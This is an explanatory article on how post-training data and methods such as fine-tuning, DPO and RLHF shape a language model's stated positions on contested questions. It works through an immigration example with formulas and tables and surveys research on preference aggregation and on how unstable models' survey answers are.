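# How post-training data shape the opinions of a language model

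## From a pretrained model to an assistant that takes positions

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, given the text so far. Developers train the model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude in two phases. In pretraining, they train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Assistants often take positions on contested matters such as immigration, abortion or the death penalty, and two assistants built from the same base model can take different positions.

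A model's opinion here means the position it states on a contested question, whether or not the model believes anything. Researchers disagree about which part of training determines these opinions, and much of the disagreement depends on how each stage works. The example question "Should our country admit more immigrants?" will illustrate how each stage can change an answer.

### The base model

Pretraining text comes largely from the web. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) put the usual amount between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. A common source is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. English makes up nearly half of any month's collection, and younger men wrote a disproportionate share of the text. An archive like this contains many incompatible answers to the immigration question, in editorials, party programmes and forum arguments.

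A base model continues the text it is given, so its answer to a question such as "Should the country admit more immigrants?" depends on where the question appears. If it comes at the end of a restrictionist party's leaflet, the most likely continuation is no. On an immigration lawyer's blog, it is probably yes. In a survey form, the model may just list the answer options without taking a position.

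*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who has to work out the psychology of the characters in a story. In its example, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a story in which Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A plausible continuation depends on what each of them wants. The paper calls the characters that a model can simulate in this way personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona more narrowly as the set of traits, values and stylistic habits that persist across documents from one speaker.

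Researchers can choose which speaker a base model writes as through the layout of the prompt. The forum template in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gives a thread's title, the opening post and the replies so far, each under a username, and ends with the name of the next user to reply. The base model then writes that user's reply. In a thread about immigration, a fitting reply from someone who has complained about rents would differ from one by someone who has praised her foreign colleagues.

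A base model can therefore give many answers to the question, and the surrounding text affects how likely each one is. Even when the question appears alone, some answers are more likely than others because of the pretraining text.

A prompt alone can also turn a pretrained model into a rough assistant. Marks and colleagues describe an early method in which developers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, so that the most likely continuation was a helpful reply. Unlike post-training, this method does not change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions.

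### Supervised fine-tuning

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts, obtain an example response to each, and train the model to reproduce those responses. Training lowers the average of −log π(*y*|*x*), where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model assigns to response *y* after prompt *x*. Each step makes the example response more likely and, since probabilities sum to one, reduces the total probability of all other responses.

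For the immigration question, an example response might be: "People disagree about this. Supporters point to unfilled jobs, opponents to the shortage of housing." After many examples like this, the model will tend to answer new contested questions by describing both sides. If the example responses had been "yes" with reasons, the model would have learned to answer that way instead. In both cases, the model also learns to answer questions in the assistant's voice, whereas a base model might have produced an argument between strangers.

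Developers rarely assemble these examples with politics in mind. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the recipe of Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. The SFT stage has 2.1 million examples. WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, supplies 302,406 of them, while 227,579 teach the use of software tools and 186,345 teach programming in Python. A question about immigration probably enters such a set because a user happened to ask it. The model then trains on the response, whether or not anyone checked which side it favored.

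### Preference optimization

In the next stage the model learns from comparisons. A preference dataset is a set of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. An invented record for the immigration question could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Should our country admit more immigrants? |
| Chosen response | Yes. Hospitals and farms have vacancies that they cannot fill, and newcomers would take many of them. |
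| Rejected response | No. Rents in the cities are already out of reach, and more arrivals would push them higher. |

Preference optimization makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, so swapping the two labels trains the model in the opposite direction on the same texts. A pair of responses about immigration can also teach the model about layout rather than immigration, for example when both list arguments for and against and the rater picked the one with the clearer layout.

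In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) deliberately paired responses that take opposing positions. One of their prompts asks how to handle violent criminals. One response calls the death penalty just and necessary, while the other rejects it because it is irreversible and courts can convict the wrong person. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote both responses, under instructions to support the death penalty in one and oppose it in the other. The researchers made two datasets from 9,453 prompts with paired responses. The datasets differ only in their labels, with the supporting response always marked as chosen in one and the opposing response always marked as chosen in the other.

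Developers can use comparisons to train a reward model, which learns to score any response, and then train the assistant to write responses that score higher. The reward model also scores answers to questions that no rater saw, so a leaning in the comparisons can spread to other subjects. Alternatively, they can skip the reward model and directly adjust the assistant's probabilities for the two responses in each comparison, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). Most methods of both kinds keep the assistant close to the reference model, which is the model the stage started from.

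The label "chosen" can come from a paid rater who reads both responses under written guidelines, or from a user who sees two answers side by side in a chatbot. Stoltz and colleagues note that the person may have to pick the more helpful response or the more harmless one, and they ask whose preferences the model learns. They also point out that annotation often depends on hidden and underpaid labour. A rater who marks the pro-immigration answer as more helpful may have liked its position or its prose, but the data contain only the choice.

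Another language model can do the rater's work by applying criteria that people wrote down. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe how this worked for Olmo 3. For 125,000 pairs, the model GPT-4.1 picked winners and losers from a pool of 23 open models. For another 125,000 pairs nobody judged the individual answers. The developers took every chosen response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and every rejected response from a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, relying on the difference in quality between the two. A further 10,000 pairs cover longer conversations. (*Alignment Pretraining* gives a smaller figure, 150,000 pairs, for its own version of the recipe.)

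*Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, explains why they wanted weak answers. In their first attempts with a model as judge, the models that wrote the candidate responses were probably all too good, and the chosen and rejected responses differed too little to teach much. None of these procedures sorts answers by their position on immigration, but if the larger model favours one side more often than the smaller one, the labels will reflect that difference too.

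### Reinforcement learning

Many recipes end with a further stage of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a program or a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. With verifiable rewards, the score comes from a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code works. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), rewards each answer relative to the others for the same prompt.

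*WildTrace* (2026) shows the whole sequence with a named dataset at each stage. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model for two passes over Dolci-Instruct-SFT. For the DPO stage, they trained the developers' own SFT model for one pass over Dolci-Instruct-DPO. For the last stage, they trained the developers' DPO model on Dolci-Instruct-RL for 450 steps of GRPO, with eight sampled answers per prompt.

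The immigration question has no correct answer, so it would not normally appear in a training stage that uses verifiable rewards, but experimenters can choose an answer to treat as correct. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and used the majority answer of a demographic group, such as Democrats, as the answer to learn. The same survey question can then supply an SFT example, a DPO pair or a GRPO reward.

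Suppose the key for the immigration question is "more", and of eight sampled answers, five are "more" and three are "fewer". GRPO raises the probability of the five and lowers that of the three. If all eight are "more", their rewards are equal, so comparing them gives no training signal. Liu and colleagues suggest this weakening of the signal as a possible reason why GRPO and DPO produce different opinions from the same training questions.

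Each training stage starts from the model the previous stage produced. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers who study a single sequence of stages therefore cannot separate the effect of the last stage from what the model inherited from earlier ones. To separate them, researchers have to vary the order of the stages or their data.

### Opinion as a stance distribution

Because an assistant samples its words, the same question can bring a yes on one occasion and a refusal on the next. One answer is thin evidence of an opinion. Bhatia and colleagues use a stance distribution: the shares of a model's sampled answers that support, oppose or stay neutral on an issue. If 100 answers to the immigration question contain 60 in favour, 30 neutral and 10 against, the distribution is (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). For a topic *T* they write it as

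*v*<sub>θ</sub>(*T*) = E<sub>*x*, *y*</sub> [ *p*(*s* | *x*, *y*, *T*) ], with *s* in {support, neutral, oppose},

where *x* is a prompt on the topic, *y* is an answer sampled from the model θ, and *p* is the probability that the answer takes stance *s*. They sampled five answers to each of 50 questions per topic. GPT-4o then assigned a probability to each of the three stances for every answer, and the researchers averaged the results. In a manual check of 100 answers, two of the authors found 92% agreement with GPT-4o's classifications.

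The neutral share distinguishes a model that always stays neutral from one that argues for immigration half the time and against it the other half. Both have the same balance of support and opposition, but a user would find them very different. The stance refers to the topic, however the question is worded, so a yes to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" counts as opposing immigration.

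The definition excludes factual knowledge. Bhatia and colleagues contrast the question about closing the gates with "What is the current immigration rate?", which has a correct answer. They started with 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries, many of them purely factual, and used GPT-4o to keep those that involve values and allow several perspectives. Some questions fall between fact and opinion. Whether immigration lowers wages is an empirical question, but a model can still answer it in a partisan way by choosing which studies to mention.

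Refusal is harder to separate from opinion, because the neutral label covers answers that weigh both sides as well as answers that decline to discuss the subject. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 WildChat items labeled neutral and classed 62% as refusals and 38% as balanced discussion. If a larger share of a model's answers is labeled neutral after training on such data, the model may have learned to decline, and it may still lean the same way as before when it does answer.

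Agreeing with the user is another separate behaviour. Blank and colleagues measured it by asking a model factual multiple-choice questions and counting how often it switched to a wrong answer after the user objected to its correct one, for example by telling it to admit its mistake. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. These rates don't directly measure political opinion, because the questions were factual, but they show that training can make a model abandon correct answers more readily. An assistant that yielded to users in this way on immigration would favour it with one user and oppose it with another, and its average stance would not describe either conversation. A test of the assistant's own stance should therefore keep the user's view out of the prompt.

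### Where the opinions come from

Researchers have proposed several accounts of what determines a stance distribution. Some are compatible. For example, the comparisons can lean one way because of the raters, and the model can lean that way because of the comparisons. The accounts lead to different predictions about what will happen when someone changes only the comparisons or only the base model.

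- The comparisons decide, because the model moves toward the positions that chosen responses take more often than rejected ones.
- The raters or rule-writers decide, because a comparison only passes on the judgement of whoever made it or wrote the criteria for it.
- The demonstrations decide, and later comparisons mostly leave the stances where SFT put them, as Bhatia and colleagues conclude for widely used preference datasets.
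- Pretraining decides, because post-training builds the assistant from speakers whose values are already in the pretraining text, a hypothesis that *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* sets out.
- Training selects a character, so that each example is evidence of what sort of speaker the assistant is, and opinions that no example mentioned come with the character, as the model of Marks and colleagues implies.
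- There is no stable opinion to fix, because the stated position changes too much with the wording and format of the question.

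## How comparisons change the probability of each answer

Preference optimization converts comparisons into rewards, which then determine a new stance distribution. Under some simplifying assumptions, this distribution has an exact formula. We can use it to calculate how far a set of comparisons could move the answers to the immigration question, and how much the reference model's answers affect the result.

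### From choices to rewards

Most methods rely on a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response *y* to a prompt *x* has a reward *r*(*x*, *y*), which is a single number. The chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(*y*<sub>1</sub> preferred to *y*<sub>2</sub>) = σ( *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>2</sub>) ), with σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*t*</sup>).

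When two responses have equal rewards, the chance that a rater prefers the first is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if the first response's reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. If a share *p* of raters prefers the first response, the difference in rewards is the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Developers train a reward model to assign the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. They do this by minimizing the average of −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*<sub>w</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>l</sub>)), where *y*<sub>w</sub> is the chosen response in a pair and *y*<sub>l</sub> the rejected one. This expression depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so a reward of 5 for a supporting answer has meaning only relative to the rewards of the other answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to every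 reward for a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the model that results from training.

### Reward minus a penalty for distance

In the second step, training adjusts the model π to maximize

E<sub>*y*∼π</sub>[ *r*(*x*, *y*) ] − β KL(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>).

The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π<sub>ref</sub>. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(*y*|*x*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*)) over answers sampled from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as π concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely gives. The penalty is β times this divergence.

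If training could reach any distribution at all, the best one would be

π\*(*y*|*x*) = π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*) exp( *r*(*x*, *y*)/β ) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) is the sum of π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) has a short proof. Moving the reward inside the logarithm of the KL term turns the objective into β log *Z*(*x*) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first part does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π\*.

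The same paper points out that SFT also minimizes a KL divergence, but in the opposite direction, from the example responses to the model. That divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for some kind of example response approaches zero, so SFT strongly discourages a model from dropping a position that the examples contain. Preference optimization protects a position with a low reward much less. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer the reference model can give keeps some probability at the optimum, though that probability can be very small, such as one in a million.

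It is often easier to work with odds. Dividing the formula for answer *a* by the formula for answer *b* removes *Z*(*x*):

π\*(*a*) / π\*(*b*) = [ π<sub>ref</sub>(*a*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*b*) ] × exp( (*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) / β ).

Preference optimization multiplies the odds that the reference model already had. It does not replace them with the raters' odds.

### The immigration question in numbers

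Suppose 30% of the reference model's answers support more immigration, 50% are neutral and 20% oppose it. For simplicity, all answers with the same position earn the same reward. Dataset A leads to rewards of 1 for supporting answers, 0 for neutral ones and −1 for opposing ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rewards correspond to a population in which 73% prefer a supporting answer to a neutral one and 88% prefer it to an opposing one. Dataset B swaps the rewards for supporting and opposing answers.

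At β = 1, dataset A multiplies the three probabilities by e, 1 and 1/e, which gives 0.815, 0.500 and 0.074. Dividing each by their sum, 1.389, gives the first row for A below.

| Training | β | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | – | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Dataset A | 1 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Dataset A | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Dataset B | 1 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
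| Dataset B | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

The objective explains why A at β = 1 stops at 59%. The reference model has an average reward of 0.10 and no penalty. A model that always supported immigration would have a reward of 1 but a penalty of 1.20, for a total of −0.20. The optimum has a reward of 0.53 and a penalty of 0.21, for a total of about 0.33, the highest that any distribution can reach. A smaller β reduces the penalty for moving further from the reference model. Halving β has the same effect on the optimum as doubling every reward, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

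At β = 1, dataset A raises the probability of the position it favours from 30% to 59%, and dataset B raises the probability of opposition from 20% to 47%. The two datasets' rewards are mirror images, but the results differ because opposition started lower.

If the three positions earn equal rewards, all three probabilities grow by the same factor, which cancels when they are divided by *Z*, so the distribution stays at 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. Rewarding layout alone can still shift the distribution if layout is correlated with position. Suppose a clear layout earns a reward of 1 and any other layout earns 0. If 60% of supporting answers, 40% of neutral answers and 20% of opposing answers have a clear layout, then at β = 1 the probability of support rises from 0.30 to 0.35 and that of opposition falls from 0.20 to 0.16.

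The reference model's starting probabilities matter most for rare positions. Suppose the reference model supports immigration in 60% of its answers, is neutral in 39.9% and opposes it in 0.1%. Dataset B at β = 1 multiplies the odds of opposing against supporting by e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, as before, but opposing answers still reach only about 0.4%. *SAGE* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards under the same objective, derives from this multiplication that answers that were already common become dominant and rare ones stay suppressed. In theory, a small enough β would overcome the low starting probability. At β = 0.1, the optimum for this example puts opposing answers at 98%.

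### How DPO reaches the same optimum

Computing *Z*(*x*) requires a sum over every possible response, which is impractical. Reinforcement learning avoids the sum by working from sampled answers, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid both the sum and the separate reward model. They solved the formula for the reward:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log( π\*(*y*|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*) ) + β log *Z*(*x*).

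The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so *Z*(*x*) cancels. What remains expresses the chance of each recorded choice through the probabilities of the assistant and the reference model alone. DPO minimizes the average of

−log σ( β log[ π(*y*<sub>w</sub>|*x*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub>|*x*) ] − β log[ π(*y*<sub>l</sub>|*x*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub>|*x*) ] ).

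The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) in place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity an implicit reward. It is positive when the model is more likely than the reference model to give the response. With enough comparisons of all answers, and a model flexible enough to fit them, DPO reaches the same π\* as the two-step method.

The gradient of the loss shows what one training step does. For each pair, the step raises log π(*y*<sub>w</sub>|*x*) and lowers log π(*y*<sub>l</sub>|*x*), with a strength proportional to

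β σ( *r̂*(*x*, *y*<sub>l</sub>) − *r̂*(*x*, *y*<sub>w</sub>) ),

where *r̂* is the implicit reward. The σ factor is large when the model still ranks the pair the wrong way round and small when it already ranks it correctly. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting the model can degenerate.

Dataset A shows how the weighting stops the model from changing. At the start of training, the model equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The supporting answer is chosen in 88% of the pairs that contain a supporting and an opposing answer, so the net push is toward support. At the optimum for β = 1, the implicit reward of the supporting answer is 2 higher than that of the opposing answer. Pairs that favour support then have a weight of 0.12, and pairs that favour opposition have a weight of 0.88. The total push is now equal in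 both directions, because 88% of pairs have a weight of 0.12 and 12% have a weight of 0.88.

### Raters who disagree

In that calculation, the 12% of dissenting choices keep the model from moving further toward the majority's answer. A minority's influence depends on β. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and 70% of raters prefer the first. The difference in rewards is log(0.7/0.3), and the odds of the first answer at the optimum are (0.7/0.3)<sup>1/β</sup>. At β = 1 the model gives the first answer 70% of the time, matching the raters. This rises to 84% at β = 0.5 and 99.98% at β = 0.1.

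Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the general rule for two answers: the optimal probability of *y* is proportional to π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) *p*<sup>1/β</sup>, where *p* is the share of raters who prefer *y*. They say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent is between 10 and 100. In their example, when 80% of raters prefer one answer and β = 0.1, the other answer has a probability of 0.0001%.

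With three or more answers, there may be no way to give each answer a single reward that fits the raters' choices, a problem that arises before β has any effect. The Bradley-Terry model requires log-odds to add up, so if they are 1 for supporting over neutral and 1 for neutral over opposing, they must be 2 for supporting over opposing. If 73% of raters choose the first answer in each of these comparisons, the ranking is consistent, but all three log-odds are about 1, which violates the condition. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure the violation by adding the log-odds around each triangle of responses, which would give zero for a consistent set of rewards. They show that larger networks and more data reduce other sources of error but not this one. Disagreement among raters is a natural cause of the violation. Shirali,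 Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a mixture of groups may not fit the Bradley-Terry model even if each group does.

Training still produces rewards in such cases. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when the data do not record who made each choice, the learned rewards rank answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative. The theorem assumes unlimited data in which all pairs appear equally often.

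The Borda winner can differ from the answer that most people prefer. For example, 55% of raters might rank the answers to the immigration question, from best to worst, as supporting, neutral, opposing, while the other 45% rank them as neutral, opposing, supporting. The table shows the share of raters who prefer the answer in each row to the answer in each column.

| Answer | Over supporting | Over neutral | Over opposing | Average |
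|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Neutral | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Opposing | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority of raters prefers the supporting answer to either alternative, but the neutral answer has the highest average win rate because every rater prefers it to the opposing one. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards are about 0.53 for neutral, 0 for supporting and −0.99 for opposing. The original reference model gives supporting, neutral and opposing answers with probabilities 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. Training it on these rewards with β = 1 reduces supporting answers from 30% to about 25%. With β = 0.1, more than 99% of answers are neutral. Someone who saw only the trained model might conclude that the raters wanted neutrality.

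The outcome also depends on which answers the developers give the raters to compare. Shirali and colleagues show that, even with unlimited data, DPO ranks answers by a Borda count weighted by how often each alternative appears in the comparisons. In the example above, the neutral answer leads because it easily beats opposing answers. If opposing answers make up less than a tenth of the responses in the dataset, the supporting answer ranks first, even though the raters' views haven't changed.

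Shirali and colleagues tested this sensitivity on a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They used the answers to estimate rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. "C", the second most negative of the four options, won the Borda count although it was no group's favourite. "D" ("not at all likely") came first when the groups' rewards were averaged. A moderate change in how often each option appeared as an alternative changed the Borda winner. They calculated this from survey data without training a language model, but the result suggests that how often each option appears as an alternative can matter for ordinary distributions of opinion.

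Comparisons also don't record how strongly a rater prefers an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The few who need the grant care a great deal, but each of their choices counts no more than anyone else's, so the trained chatbot mentions the grant less. If users gave numerical ratings, a standard regression would recover the average benefit to users. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always do so from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. They add that giving more weight to strong preferences could let a small group with extreme views dominate.

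Borda counts also reward strategic voting. If the 55% in the example falsely claimed to prefer opposing answers to neutral ones, the neutral answer's average would drop to 45%, and their favourite would win with 55%.

One remedy is to train a reward model that shows disagreement by outputting a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in reward on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data. The method could therefore detect that the labels mixed two standards without being given that information. It does not settle how to weigh one group against another.

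Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how badly pooling can serve users on average. They say a single reward model fits a "mythical user". They judge a training method by the worst-case ratio between the best average satisfaction any permitted model could achieve and the average satisfaction the method achieves. For DPO and the reward-model route, this ratio can grow exponentially with how sharply users distinguish between answers. For Nash learning, which looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats in head-to-head comparisons, it grows only in proportion to that sharpness. These bounds are for the least favourable populations, so they do not measure the loss for a typical preference dataset.

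### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term preference collapse for when a trained model virtually disregards a minority's preference. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method that uses a reward model.) In their first example, 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. Without any penalty, the model that maximizes reward gives the first answer every time.

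The KL penalty prevents this extreme, but it introduces the reference model's leanings. At β = 1, the trained model's odds are the raters' odds multiplied by the reference model's, so they match the raters' odds only if the reference model was evenly split. Suppose the reference model gives the first answer 99% of the time and 70% of raters prefer the second. The trained model then gives the first answer 98% of the time at β = 1, and the second answer 98% of the time at β = 0.1. The reference model's leaning dominates in the first case and the raters' preference in the second, so neither result is close to the raters' 70/30 split.

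Xiao and colleagues found that lopsided reference models are common. They sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and from OPT-1.3B. The reference model's relative probability for the two was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks as the text gets longer. The finding is therefore limited as evidence about opinions, because two texts that both favour immigration can have very different probabilities, and a model can be lopsided between texts without favouring either side of an issue.

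To fix this, they replace the KL penalty with a bonus for variety. They derive a differential equation that any such term must satisfy if the optimum is to match the reward model's preferences. Its solution, apart from terms that do not affect the result, is −log π(*y*|*x*), so training maximizes the average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − log π(*y*|*x*). The average of −log π(*y*|*x*) is the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its answers. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)) and does not depend on the reference model. If there are two answers and the reward model prefers one to the other 70/30, the trained model gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%.

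The method damaged the text when applied directly, because most strings of tokens are gibberish and nothing reliably excludes them without the reference model. Perplexity, a score that is low for predictable text, was about 7 for OPT-1.3B after standard training and 2,344 after the new method. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the variety bonus only to responses whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold, and keep the KL penalty for the rest. This conditional version reduced the average divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B at β = 1, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The Llama model's answers were also longer, at 254 tokens against 108, and somewhat less predictable. The test uses the reward model as the standard, so any distortion from pooling the raters' choices remains.

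Slocum and colleagues propose a more gradual change. The KL penalty rewards both variety and answers that are likely under the reference model. They weight the two separately, with α for variety and β for closeness to the reference model. When there are two answers, the optimal probability of each answer *y* is then proportional to π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)<sup>β/α</sup> *p*<sup>1/α</sup>. At α = 1, the raters' shares *p* enter the formula unchanged, and a small β can still limit the influence of the reference model.

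In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, intermediate values of α worked better than full proportionality. One suggested reason is noise in the labels. Raters of HH-RLHF disagree in 37% of cases, and much of that may be error. If 30% of the labels are mistakes, a model that reproduces them 30% of the time gives worse answers, and exaggerating the majority preference improves them. On immigration, a 30% minority probably holds a different view. The labels look the same in both cases, so a training method that exaggerates the majority preference does so whether the minority is mistaken or disagrees.

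Slocum and colleagues identify the KL penalty as a cause of lost diversity, but according to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximizing average reward pushes the model toward a single answer and the KL term opposes that push. The formula supports the 2026 paper on the direction of each effect, because lowering β weakens the penalty and makes the optimum more extreme. Slocum and colleagues are right that the penalty, as usually weighted, does not preserve the raters' shares, and that strengthening it also ties the model more closely to the reference model's opinions.

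### Where training departs from the optimum

These results treat each prompt separately and assume that the model can produce any distribution over answers. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so comparisons about housing can change its answers about immigration. The formula cannot predict that effect because it takes the rewards for each prompt as given.

Real datasets are also finite and often contain only one comparison per prompt, which makes the preference look unanimous. The log-odds of a unanimous preference are infinite, as Wills and colleagues note, so the best-fitting difference in rewards is infinite too. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) concludes that the model then overfits regardless of β. An alternative loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), gives the difference in log-ratios between the chosen and rejected responses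 a finite target of 1/(2β). In DPO, the gradient from a pair shrinks as the model learns that pair but never reaches zero. Developers usually stop training long before the probabilities reach their limit.

DPO also constrains only the responses that appear in comparisons. Wills and colleagues point out that both responses in a pair can become less likely while their ratio moves in the intended direction. Suppose every comparison pairs a supporting answer with an opposing one, and the supporting answer is labelled as preferred. Training could lower the probability of support from 0.30 to 0.20 and of opposition from 0.20 to 0.05, which raises the odds of support over opposition from 1.5 to 4 as intended. The probability of a neutral answer would then rise from 0.50 to 0.75, although no neutral answer was in the data. In a related result for IPO, *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves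 that when the comparisons leave some answers out, a model can fit them perfectly and still end up arbitrarily far from the reference model in KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, but only those it samples. With eight samples per prompt, a position that has a probability of 0.001 turns up for fewer than one prompt in a hundred. A training run of ordinary length may therefore end far below the optimum of 98% for such a position at β = 0.1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts qualitatively that a low β can also cause another problem when the network cannot represent π\* exactly. As β falls, any small advantage in reward would outweigh closeness to the reference model, and training would tend toward a network that gives only a few high-reward answers, even where π\* would keep many.

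Early stopping leaves the model between the reference model and the optimum, which usually reduces the exaggeration of majorities. Xiao and colleagues accept that it reduces the bias they describe, but object that the target of training stays biased, so longer training brings the bias back. Bhatia and colleagues found that training on the same comparisons moved models' stances differently depending on whether the algorithm was PPO, DPO or simple preference optimization (SimPO). The formula for π\* does not apply to SimPO, because its loss has no reference model and scores a response by its average log-probability per token.

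## The view that models have no stable opinion to change

The formulas for preference optimization start with the reference model's distribution of stances and reweight it. Sceptics object that a language model has no single distribution of stances, because the distribution changes with the question's wording, the answer format and who seems to be asking. If a new format can change a model's answer to a question about immigration from yes to no, a difference between two models may come from the test rather than their training.

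### Forced choice and free text

Much of the early evidence on models' politics came from the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents pick one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website converts the answers into an economic score (left to right) and a social score (libertarian to authoritarian), each between −10 and 10. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), 24 conversational models had an average economic score of −3.69 and an average social score of −4.19, which puts them on the libertarian left.

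Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that ten of twelve earlier papers using the Political Compass Test had pressed models to choose an option. They gave the test to ten models without that pressure. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never chose an option, while a version of Mistral 7B chose most often, for 76% of the propositions. In a sample of 100 answers that did not count as a choice, the models stressed that they could not express an opinion in 95% and gave arguments for both sides in 63%. Only 6% were refusals.

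The researchers then added increasingly forceful instructions, up to a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied, GPT-4 hardly ever did, and the Llama 2 models stopped answering once the threats began. Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only under such pressure, that side is poor evidence of its values. A forced choice might still reveal a leaning that doesn't show in balanced answers, but users who ask normally would see the balanced answers.

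Small changes of wording also changed the models' answers. The researchers took the two models that complied most, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, and rephrased only the question that introduced each proposition. Mistral agreed under one phrasing and disagreed under another on 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 did so on 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Its overall position ranged from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), a greater distance than the test's website put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Random sampling cannot explain these contradictions, because the researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most likely token each time.

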